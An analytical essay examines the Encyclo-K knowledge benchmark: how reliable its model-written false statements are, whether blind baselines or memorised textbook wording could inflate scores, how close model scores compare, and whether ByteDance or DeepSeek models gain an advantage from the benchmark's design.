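Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) tested this with simpler material in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, sentences that each contained a known fact, such as a musician's country of birth. The model paraphrased each sentence, then replaced one key term to make it false, for example "Scotland" with "Ireland". The researchers checked a sample of the results by hand and found that 99% of the altered sentences were false.

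When asked which sentences contained misinformation, the same model caught only 21.9% of its own false sentences by answering directly and 58.2% by reasoning step by step. Its overall accuracy with reasoning was 73.5%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 69.28%. Almost none of the false sentences were mislabelled, so the model's failure to recognise them must have had another cause.

The model probably missed errors because it lacked knowledge. It caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more visits, and those subjects presumably appear more often in its training data. DeepSeek-R1 may similarly lack knowledge of some textbook subjects, such as agriculture.

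The comparison is limited because DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger model and its false statements are much longer. Liang and colleagues give only DeepSeek-R1's combined accuracy on true and false statements, and separate figures would help.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's published results imply that it accepted about 89% of the true sentences. If DeepSeek-R1 accepted true statements at the same rate, it must have rejected only about half of the false ones. This could be because many of the false statements contain well-hidden errors, or because the label error rate is well above 1.5%. Only a better check of the labels could distinguish these explanations.

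If DeepSeek-R1 instead rejected 89% of the false statements but accepted only half of the true ones, the false labels would look fairly sound. The true statements would need more checking, since some may be missing a condition or out of date. The model might also have rejected statements too readily.

Some label errors can even raise DeepSeek-R1's score. If the model makes the mistake of never counting 0 as a natural number, it may write a statement that includes 0 and label it false. When it later judges the statement, it will probably repeat the mistake and get credit for matching the label.

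### How often do other attempts fail?

Kadotani and colleagues report that 99% of their machine-written false sentences were really false. This is encouraging, but they replaced one term in a short sentence, which is about the easiest way to make it false. If they checked 100 false sentences, as they did with true ones, one failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. FACTOR and BrokenMath have similar rates. FACTOR's was about 2% after automatic filtering, and BrokenMath had one possibly true theorem in 100 after expert review. An incorrect rewording caused that error too.

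AutoBencher's model writes questions with correct answers, so its error rate measures something different. Li and colleagues report a rate of about 5%, with 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. For the subjects based on Wikipedia, crowdworkers judged whether each answer was correct according to a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had selected from the article. If the paragraph did not contain the answer, an annotator got the whole article. Doctoral students in computer science checked the mathematics.

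A model with the right answer in front of it still got about one in 20 wrong, although newer models would probably do better. This rate can't be applied to Encyclo-K's false statements, because the page where an annotator can look up a right answer often doesn't settle whether a new claim is false.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a closer comparison because it used a model to write wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo added six options to questions that had four. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for options marked wrong that might be right, and human experts reviewed the ones it flagged and removed any that were not clearly wrong.

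Wang and colleagues list 2,266 cases of such options but do not say whether they counted options or questions. They seem to have counted questions, because about 2,000 of the finished benchmark's 12,032 questions have fewer than ten options. The average across all questions is 9.47 options, so about 6,400 are missing. That would be at most 9% of the options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and experts may have removed some for other reasons, such as being too close to the right answer.

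Even a 9% error rate among options can affect many questions when each question has six new options. Similarly, a modest error rate for statements in Encyclo-K becomes a much higher one for questions. But GPT-4 Turbo's task was harder in one respect, because it had to write six more plausible wrong answers to a question that already had three. DeepSeek-R1 had to add only one error per passage and could choose where to put it.

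Options meant to be wrong can also turn out to be right when no model wrote them. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) expanded 12,000 Turkish questions from five options to ten, using a language model to choose which options to copy from other questions in the same section. In an audit of 200 questions, one set of records marks 47 as having more than one right answer, and another marks 31, of which 25 were still unresolved. This disagreement shows that a single review of 200 items can be an unreliable basis for an error rate.

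Bayram's results also show how such errors can make a test look harder than it is. One model's score on 981 questions fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It fell by 24.4 points on questions with negative wording and by only 5.9 points on the others. If a question asks which of several places is *not* a river, a copied option that names a mountain is also a right answer, but a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

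| Source | What was supposed to be wrong | How many were checked | How many failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Altered textbook passages | 200 | None found |
| Kadotani and colleagues | Sentences with one term replaced | A sample, probably 100 | 1% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Altered theorems, after expert review | 100 | 1%, possibly true |
| Wang and colleagues | Options written by GPT-4 Turbo | All, by a model and then experts | At most about 9% |
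| Bayram | Options copied from other questions | 200 questions | 16% to 24% of questions |

These tasks all differ from Encyclo-K's, but even short substitutions and theorems that an expert had reviewed failed about 1% of the time. For Encyclo-K, DeepSeek-R1 altered long passages on hundreds of topics, with instructions to be as deceptive as possible, so a label error rate of a few percent seems more likely than one close to zero.

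Until August 2026, MathArena also made false theorems by altering true ones. As *Beyond Benchmarks* explains, MathArena's test of false claims now uses only earlier claims that the main result of a new paper refutes, such as a recently disproved conjecture. A model independently works out a refutation and checks it against the paper, and then a person reviews the result. MathArena made the change because models had become too good at the old version, but the labels should also be more reliable because each claim has a published refutation. Textbooks contain far fewer refuted claims than true ones, so the same method could not produce 21,494 statements for Encyclo-K.

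### Do experts make fewer mistakes?

People make mistakes too, which is a natural defence of Encyclo-K. People wrote MMLU's questions, mostly for exams, and Wang and colleagues' reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the questions they considered for MMLU-Pro. In 2024, researchers rechecked several thousand MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

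Harder questions can have higher error rates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, then used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's makers ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

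The way they selected questions probably explains part of this. They accepted only questions that leading models failed to answer, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that test easily. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter removes 76 of the 95 sound questions but keeps all five bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

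Liang and colleagues did not filter statements in this way, so Encyclo-K should not have the same problem. Their prompt does encourage similar statements by asking for errors that even outstanding students would struggle to find, since a supposedly false statement is hardest to recognise as false when it contains no error. But the prompt affects only what DeepSeek-R1 writes, and no later step favours statements that models get wrong.

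If Encyclo-K's label error rate is below 1.5%, its false statements are more reliable than the answer keys of many benchmarks that experts wrote. But the error rates for Encyclo-K and for those benchmarks come from different kinds of checks. The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. People found many of the errors only by comparing the answers with published research. Liang and colleagues do not describe such a comparison for their 200 statements.

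Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, which created Humanity's Last Exam, have responded with cleaner versions. Scale Labs announced a revised offshoot called HLE-Rolling, and the two organisations have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. FutureHouse had already vetted and released a smaller set of its own. Encyclo-K could also be reduced to a smaller set, since a tenth of its false statements would still be more than 2,000.

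## Can a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested?

A high score may not reflect knowledge of the subject even if every label is right. A model might separate true statements from false ones by style, because textbook authors wrote the originals and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the alterations. It might also have memorized a sentence from a textbook in its training data and label it true without understanding it.

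### Checking a claim without the evidence

A surface cue is a feature of wording, length or style that reveals a label to someone who doesn't know the subject. Researchers look for such cues with a blind baseline, which measures how well a model still does after they remove information it should need.

FEVER's altered Wikipedia claims show how strong these cues can be. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on the claims without the evidence meant for checking them. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The leading system, which saw the evidence, scored only 8 points higher.

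Negation explains much of this. In the training data, 83% of examples containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", as were 88% of those containing "failed to". The phrase "only ever" also predicted that label, at 86%. DeepSeek-R1 could easily introduce the same kind of pattern, since adding "only" is a simple way to make a true statement false.

BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have learned some of the facts from it. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler model. The version that started with word representations learned from a large body of text scored 57.3%, compared with 54.1% for the version that started with random ones, so prior knowledge had contributed little.

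*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) comes closer to Encyclo-K's true/false labels because it leaves out claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 79.09% when given only the claim and 92.24% when also given the evidence. Guessing would score about 50%.

Schuster and colleagues removed the cues by writing new claims and evidence. For example, one original claim was that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supported it. They wrote a second claim that Roth is American, with invented evidence to match, and swapped the evidence to get two refuted pairs. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. On 956 pairs made this way, the leading system scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on the original data.

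Encyclo-K can't use this solution because its questions are about the real world, where Tim Roth's nationality can't change from one question to the next. Its false statements are still partly protected, because each one copies much of the true statement it came from, so most words should appear about equally often under both labels. Any remaining cues must come from DeepSeek-R1's changes.

Liang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to match the style of the original, but they report no blind baseline to show whether it did. They also give statement lengths only for true and false statements combined. If the model tended to add explanations to make its errors more convincing, the false statements would be longer, and comparing the two average lengths would quickly reveal this.

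### Answering from the options alone

Blind baselines for multiple-choice tests usually show the model only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained on half of it and tested on the other half.

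| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

The small model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more answer options per question. A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options. If the small model learned to spot all six, it could rule them out and do about as well on the original four as it did on MMLU. The scores fit this explanation, but Chandak and colleagues did not test it directly.

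The score was even higher, 61%, on a version of MMLU for which a language model had written all the questions and options from documents. A difference between human and machine style can't explain that result, because the right answers were machine-written too. The model may have written its right answers differently from its wrong ones.

These scores show what a model can learn to exploit, which may be more than it exploits in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options.

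Some of that success may also be legitimate. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with the options "soda can", "styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine". A model could take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also work out that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable, which takes relevant knowledge.

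To distinguish shortcuts from inferring the question, Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when a model answered correctly but its guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspicious questions from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and 23% for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. A language model judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judgements 82% of the time.

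Averaged over 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on the questions with shortcuts and 77% on the rest, and removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. So a test can contain shortcuts without raising scores much, at least for models that haven't trained on it.

Making a test harder can also leave more questions with more than one right answer. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of such questions rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", but GPT-4 Turbo added "does not change" as a wrong answer. A model that sometimes chooses "does not change" will score lower, even though that answer is also correct.

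### A blind baseline for Encyclo-K

An Encyclo-K statement comes with no evidence or separate question to hide, so a blind baseline would need a different design. The easiest would blank out the statement text and keep the numerals and options. The prompt would then show only that option A is "IV, V, VIII", option B is "I, II, III", and so on.

If the program that builds the options makes wrong ones by changing one or two statements in the right one, the right option's statements will tend to recur, and a model could find the answer by counting them. In the paper's seven-option example, statement I appears in six options. Liang and colleagues don't explain how the program chooses wrong options, so this is only a possibility, but it could be tested without new data by giving a model only the options. A score clearly above the chance level of 17.7% would reveal a fault in the program.

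A second version would look for cues in the statements themselves. Researchers could train a small classifier on labelled statements from 50 of the books, using only length at first, then adding punctuation and common words. They could test each version of the classifier on the other 12 books and see how far its score rises above 50%.

Splitting the collection by book matters because a true statement and its false twin are so similar. If "Inverse Matrix" were in the training half and its false twin in the test half, a classifier that had memorised the first would probably label the second true as well. Its score could then fall below 50%, hiding a real cue.

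The published results limit how much today's models can be gaining from cues. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged 59.1% of single statements correctly, so its knowledge and any cues together put it only 9 points above guessing. Stronger models did better, but they also know more. The greater danger is that a developer trains a model on released statements and their labels, as Chandak and colleagues did with the options, and the model learns cues it would otherwise have missed.

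Having a model reword the true statements as well would make the styles more alike but introduce new mistakes. Another approach, recommended by Chandak and colleagues, is to remove the options, let the model answer freely, and have a second model compare its answer with the right one. In their experiment on difficult mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with correct grading (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while multiple-choice scoring agreed poorly (0.26).

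Encyclo-K can't remove its statements, but it could ask a model to identify the error in each statement it rejects. A second model could compare the answer with the reason DeepSeek-R1 recorded. This would catch a model that rejects a statement because of its style or because it misjudged a different claim. A few of the recorded reasons are wrong, so someone would have to correct those first.

### Twins in the same question

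The earlier estimate that about 5% of questions contain both twins applies if the program draws all nine statements from one subfield. If it draws them from the whole of science, only 0.3% of questions contain both. The eight statements in the paper's example all come from one textbook, which makes the higher figure more likely.

Suppose statements II and III in that example were twins. Exactly one of them would be true, so if the right option lists every true statement, it must include only one of them. That rules out A and G, which include neither, and B, which includes both. A guesser's chance of being right would rise from one in seven to one in four.

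Even if a model scoring 50% got every question with a twin right, its overall score would rise by only about 2.6 points. Twins would be easy to find in the released questions because they usually begin with the same title.

### When familiar wording helps

A model may also judge a statement more accurately when its wording resembles text the model was trained on. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at the end of a statement whether it was true.

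The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, the AUC was at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals.

Haller and colleagues then changed the form of the statements but kept their content by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. The AUC fell, and for most of these changes it fell further as the text became less like ordinary writing. They trained new probes for each version, so the AUC fell because the model's own signals had become harder to separate, not because an old probe was failing on new text.

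The decline was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a right answer on a benchmark doesn't show that the model's knowledge is robust to changes in wording. Larger models were not reliably more robust. With one type of probe, the largest model tested (70 billion parameters) was the least robust, but simply asking the models whether a statement was true showed slightly more robustness in larger ones.

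This matters for Encyclo-K because its true statements keep much of their textbook wording. A model might accept one of them but fail to recognise the same fact in a student's own words. The evidence is indirect because Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases or true statements that a model had rewritten to be false, and a typo is a different kind of change from a good rewording. To settle the question for Encyclo-K, researchers could ask experts to reword a few hundred true statements and compare a model's accuracy on the two versions.

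### Recognising a passage from a book

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model has seen a particular book. The researchers took passages from 165 books and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each. The tested model then had to pick the original from the four versions. Since models often favour certain positions in a list, the researchers repeated each question in all 24 possible orders.

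A model that often picks the original may only be good at telling human writing from machine writing. Duarte and colleagues therefore compared models' results on older books with their results on books published from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have trained on. If a model does much better on an older book than on the new ones, the older book was probably in its training data.

The method separated the two groups well, with an average AUC of 0.92 across five models. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 chose the original passage from the older books 72% and 73% of the time. Ten people who tried the same task scored 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

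ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 recognised passages far more easily than they recited them. When Duarte and colleagues gave them the first 32 tokens of a passage, ChatGPT completed it correctly in 1.4% of cases and Claude 2.1 in 8%. A true/false test requires only recognition, so a developer can't rule out memorisation by showing that a model can't reproduce a textbook.

Many of the older books were bestsellers, which people quote widely online. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) later applied the method to technical books, which are closer to Encyclo-K's sources. It used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes books on programming and data. Most of the text was behind a paywall.

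For the paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, which suggests that OpenAI trained it on some of these books. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to chance, at 0.56 and 0.54. The GPT-4o result is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.96) because only five of the books came out after its training data ended. Two of those five had been partly available earlier as drafts, though this would tend to make the estimate too low. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive.

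The same experiment shows how well a model can do from style alone. On the books published after their training data ended, the models still picked the human original more often than chance:

| Model | Original chosen (chance level 25%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |

Better models are better at telling a human passage from a machine's rewording, though GPT-4o's figure may include some memory of the two early drafts. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once a model reaches 96% on unseen books, the method may no longer detect memory in individual paragraphs. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may already be near that limit.

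The task is harder in Encyclo-K. The paraphrases in these studies reworded every sentence, and the model saw all the versions side by side. In Encyclo-K, DeepSeek-R1 may change only a few words to make a statement false, and the tested model usually sees either the true statement or its false version, not both. The 78% is therefore a reason to run a blind baseline on Encyclo-K, but it can't be used to estimate the baseline's score.

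### What memory does to a score

Encyclo-K benefits from making false statements out of true ones, because a vague memory of a textbook would not help a model much. For example, the false version of the "Inverse Matrix" statement repeats the opening of the true one word for word. A model that accepts whatever sounds familiar would accept both and get one right and one wrong, the same score it would expect from guessing.

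Remembering the exact text would help a model far more. A model that remembers the line "x = A⁻¹b" can reject "x = b" because it doesn't match, without knowing why both sides of the equation are multiplied by the inverse. "Inverse Matrix" resembles a chapter that has a draft from 2015, so many models have probably trained on some version of that chapter.

A model that has memorized a textbook's exact wording can even score points that an expert would lose. A mathematician might reject "Inverse Matrix" because it omits a condition, while the model would accept it because it matches the book. The model would also reject an altered statement that is still true, such as "five colours are enough", because it differs from the book, and so would match the statement's incorrect label.

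Remembering what a textbook says is a kind of knowledge, and students get credit for it too. But two models could get the same score even if only one could apply the facts to a new case.

DeepSeek-R1 does not seem to have memorized most of these books, since it classified only 69.28% of single statements correctly. But that score is an average over 62 books, so the model could have memorized nearly all of a few famous ones and very little of others. Results for each book would help to show whether it did.

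### Do new combinations prevent memorisation?

Liang and colleagues accept that single statements may be in a model's training data, and rely on the number of possible combinations. Drawing nine statements from the whole collection gives:

43,019! / (9! × 43,010!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁶

But a model that has learned the labels doesn't need to memorise any combinations. The 43,019 labels would fit in about 5 kilobytes, although the model would also have to connect each label to its text.

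A model that has memorized the 21,525 true statements exactly could answer correctly without seeing the false ones, by rejecting any statement that differs from the true ones. The true statements come from textbooks published before the benchmark existed, so keeping DeepSeek-R1's false statements secret would not prevent this.

Liang and colleagues suggest releasing new question sets over time so that models can't overfit to any one set. But if the program draws statements at random for each set, one set will include about 65% of all the statements, two sets together about 88%, and five sets together more than 99%.

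If the correct option always lists every matching statement, the answer to a question also reveals the labels of all eight to ten statements in it. After a few releases, a developer could reconstruct nearly the whole list of labels, and a new question set would only recombine the same statements.

In a standard contamination check, Balepur and colleagues search the web for each question and its answer, and count the item as contaminated only if all of it appears there. They do not count pages that contain only the relevant knowledge, so a newly assembled Encyclo-K question would pass even if every true statement in it came from a textbook that anyone can download.

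### What the five question sets show

Liang and colleagues generated five question sets with different random seeds and tested three models on each.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.32% | 48.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.34% | 38.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.35% | 26.55% |

The models ranked in the same order on all five sets. Liang and colleagues conclude that the design resists "memorization-based shortcuts", but the experiment could not have detected memorised statements because all five sets draw on the same collection. A model that had memorised half the labels would benefit about equally on every set, so its scores would be stable but too high. A model that had memorised all the labels would rank first on every set.

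What the experiment does show is that the choice of questions adds little noise. If each set had 5,038 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 points between DeepSeek-R1's best and worst scores, and the actual gap was 2.5. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct varied by 3.2 points, somewhat more than chance would usually explain, but still not by much. (DeepSeek-R1's main score of 48.99% is just above the range of its five others.)

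The stable order of the models is also unsurprising, because their scores are far apart. Qwen3-32B's best score is 8 points below DeepSeek-R1's worst, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's best is almost 10 points below Qwen3-32B's worst.

A stable ranking of models is poor evidence about contamination, as results from MMLU show. Balepur and colleagues found 45% of their sample of MMLU questions online. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest, though some of that gap may exist because popular exam questions are easier. But the ten models stayed in the same order when the researchers removed the contaminated questions from all 12 of their benchmarks.

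A better test would compare statements from books that could have been in a model's training data with statements from books that could not. Liang and colleagues could add a few textbooks published after the training data ended, make false statements from them in the same way, and compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on older books in the same subjects. They would need to choose new books without earlier editions or online drafts, and to account for the fact that newer books may cover newer and harder material. A second model trained on neither group would help them measure any difference in difficulty, because any difference in its scores would come from the books themselves.

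## Do the scores compare models fairly?

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 62.07% on Encyclo-K and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.75%, the two best results that Liang and colleagues report. Guessing would score about 17.7%. The two models differ by 16 questions out of 5,038. Chance alone can produce a gap of almost two points between equally good models, so these scores don't show which model is better.

The order of close models can also depend on how researchers average the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads OpenAI's o3 58.93% to 58.36% when every question counts equally, but o3 leads 59.75% to 59.61% when each of the 62 subfields counts equally.

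### How much do scores vary between disciplines?

| Discipline | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1,242 | 64.1% | 62.6% | 51.2% |
| Engineering | 881 | 66.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| Literature | 825 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Medicine | 736 | 65.1% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| History | 686 | 51.2% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| Law | 189 | 70.4% | 64.0% | 50.3% |
| Economics | 124 | 70.2% | 74.2% | 56.5% |
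| Agriculture | 112 | 56.3% | 51.8% | 33.9% |
| Education | 109 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 54.1% |
| Management | 73 | 68.5% | 67.1% | 45.2% |
| Philosophy | 61 | 73.8% | 65.6% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 3 Pro by eight points in philosophy, but that is a difference of only five questions (45 right answers against 40). Gemini 3 Pro's six-point lead in history is better evidence of a real difference because it amounts to 43 questions.

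Liang and colleagues call agriculture the most challenging discipline and suggest that models see little about it in training, or that it depends on regional knowledge. It is clearly the hardest for DeepSeek-R1, but for the strongest models it is about as hard as literature and history. The best scores are 56.3% in agriculture, 57.0% in literature and 57.4% in history. All the agriculture questions also seem to come from one textbook, so the low scores may be due to the book rather than the subject.

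### How much does step-by-step reasoning help?

Some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Liang and colleagues tested eight of these models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, both ways.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.32% | 16.04% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.03% | 18.30% | 1.27 |
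| Qwen3-4B | 18.18% | 23.64% | 5.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.61% | 26.78% | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.98% | 30.79% | 12.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.59% | 31.56% | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.81% | 37.28% | 9.47 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 28.70% | 43.25% | 14.55 |

(The text of the paper gives the gain for Qwen3-32B as 0.47 points, evidently a misprint for 9.47.)

The largest model gains the most from reasoning, but Qwen3-14B gains more than two larger models because its score without reasoning was so low. With reasoning mode off, its answers averaged only 41 tokens, compared with 818 for Qwen3-8B and 996 for Qwen3-4B. The two smaller models were apparently still working through the statements.

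Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation that Encyclo-K penalises shortcuts. But it also makes models harder to compare, because a model that tends to answer briefly can lose many points. Judging by the direct answers alone, Qwen3-14B seems to know no more than Qwen3-4B, but it leads by seven points when both models use reasoning.

The gain from reasoning is smaller for later Qwen3 models, which come in separate reasoning and chat versions. The reasoning version leads by 4.9 points at 4 billion parameters, by 3.9 at 30 billion, and by only 1.4 (51.77% to 50.40%) for the 235-billion pair, which Liang and colleagues don't discuss. The newer chat versions probably write out more of their working anyway.

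### What have later models scored?

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives Encyclo-K scores for nine models, eight of which are not in the Encyclo-K paper. Three of the nine are ByteDance Seed's own. The card also gives the nine models' scores on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test covering 285 graduate disciplines.

| Model | Developer | Encyclo-K | SuperGPQA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
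| Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 65.7% | 68.7% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 64.9% | 73.8% | 8.9 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | ByteDance | 64.5% | 67.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 63.3% | 70.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 61.0% | 67.9% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 60.0% | 72.7% | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 58.0% | 65.5% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 53.0% | 60.5% | 7.5 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | ByteDance | 52.1% | 61.6% | 9.5 |

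These scores should not be ranked together with the paper's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.75% in the paper and 64.9% in the card. That difference is four times as large as Seed2.0 Pro's lead over Gemini. ByteDance may have used a later version of Gemini, a different reasoning setting or a new set of questions. GPT-5.2 scored a point lower in the card than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, did in the paper, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 has less knowledge.

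ByteDance posted the *Seed2.0 Model Card* on June 30, 2026, but the models are older. An updated results table on ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* web page labels them "0215", presumably for February 15. That table adds an April version of Seed2.0 Lite and includes SuperGPQA, but not Encyclo-K.

ByteDance released the next generation, Seed2.1, on June 23, 2026 (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* also reports no Encyclo-K scores, so ByteDance's latest scores on the benchmark are for models from about February 2026 or earlier.

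Newer models would probably score higher. The earlier card lists SuperGPQA scores of 67.9% for GPT-5.2 and 73.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the Seed2.1 page lists 72.7% for GPT-5.5 and 76.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Does Encyclo-K favour ByteDance's models?

ByteDance has a stake in the benchmark. Eight of the paper's 17 authors, including two of the three corresponding authors, list ByteDance Seed as an affiliation. In the model card, ByteDance Seed describes Encyclo-K as one of "two new benchmarks" it designed, and as a way to test what a model has learned at different stages of training.

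Using a benchmark during development can raise a model's score without anyone cheating. If a team repeatedly compares two mixtures of training data and keeps the one that produces the higher score on Encyclo-K, its model will become better suited to the test than a model whose developers never looked at the test. The card doesn't describe any such choice for Seed2.0, but using the test to check on training would make one easy.

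Seed2.0 Pro ranks first on Encyclo-K and fourth on SuperGPQA, and Seed2.0 Lite ranks third and sixth. The smallest model, Seed2.0 Mini, ranks lower on Encyclo-K, where it is last, than on SuperGPQA, where it is eighth. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order.

The sizes of the scores suggest the same thing as the ranks. Every model scores lower on Encyclo-K than on SuperGPQA, but Seed2.0 Pro and Lite drop by only 3 points, while the six models from other companies drop by 6.9 to 12.7. The card lists eight tests under "Science", including MMLU-Pro and two health tests, and Encyclo-K is the only one on which Seed2.0 Pro comes first.

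However, SuperGPQA shares five authors with Encyclo-K, including two from ByteDance Seed, so it is not an independent check. If their involvement helps ByteDance's models, it may do so on both tests, and comparing the two would then understate the advantage. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because academics and experts they recruited made it without ByteDance. It also ranks Seed2.0 Pro fourth and Lite sixth, though it covers only three sciences.

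This evidence is only suggestive, partly because it covers just nine models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash changes rank the most, falling from second on SuperGPQA to sixth on Encyclo-K. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81. Seed2.0 Lite is only 1.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on Encyclo-K, so its third place could be due to chance.

ByteDance's larger models could also be better at what Encyclo-K tests. More than a third of its questions are in Chinese, and a company whose main chatbot serves Chinese users has good reason to train on Chinese textbooks. That would be a real strength, but the combined score would mislead someone choosing a model for work in English. ByteDance could largely settle the question by publishing separate scores for Chinese and English.

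There is also some evidence against a general bias towards ByteDance's models. An earlier ByteDance model, Doubao-1.6-thinking, came seventh in the paper with only 50.97%. On LPFQA, ByteDance's other new benchmark, Seed2.0 Pro only ties for third and Lite comes seventh. ByteDance also dropped Encyclo-K from later results, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to advertise its lead.

*Play Favorites* (2025) describes a similar problem in a study of models that grade their own and other models' answers. Some graders seemed to give their own answers higher marks, but the paper warns that this may not be bias, since the other answers may have been worse. Researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, to tell the difference. For ByteDance's scores, that measure would be a test of the same textbook knowledge made by people with no connection to any of the developers.

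### Can the model that writes the errors have an advantage?

DeepSeek's models, like ByteDance's, could benefit from how Encyclo-K was made. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the false statements and then scored 48.99% on the benchmark.

Models tend to score higher on tests they generate themselves. *Silencer* (2025) tested each model on its own benchmark and on those generated by the other models. Average self-bias was 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another, where a higher figure means a larger advantage on a model's own benchmark. Some models, though, did worse on machine-generated benchmarks in general. These figures can't be read as score differences on Encyclo-K, because there the model alters existing statements instead of writing a whole test.

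The model that writes the questions may also grade the answers, which adds another possible bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates the two roles. A test set may favor the model that wrote it, a grader may give its own answers too much credit, and a model that does both may compound the two biases. Encyclo-K has only the first risk, because a simple program grades the answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key.

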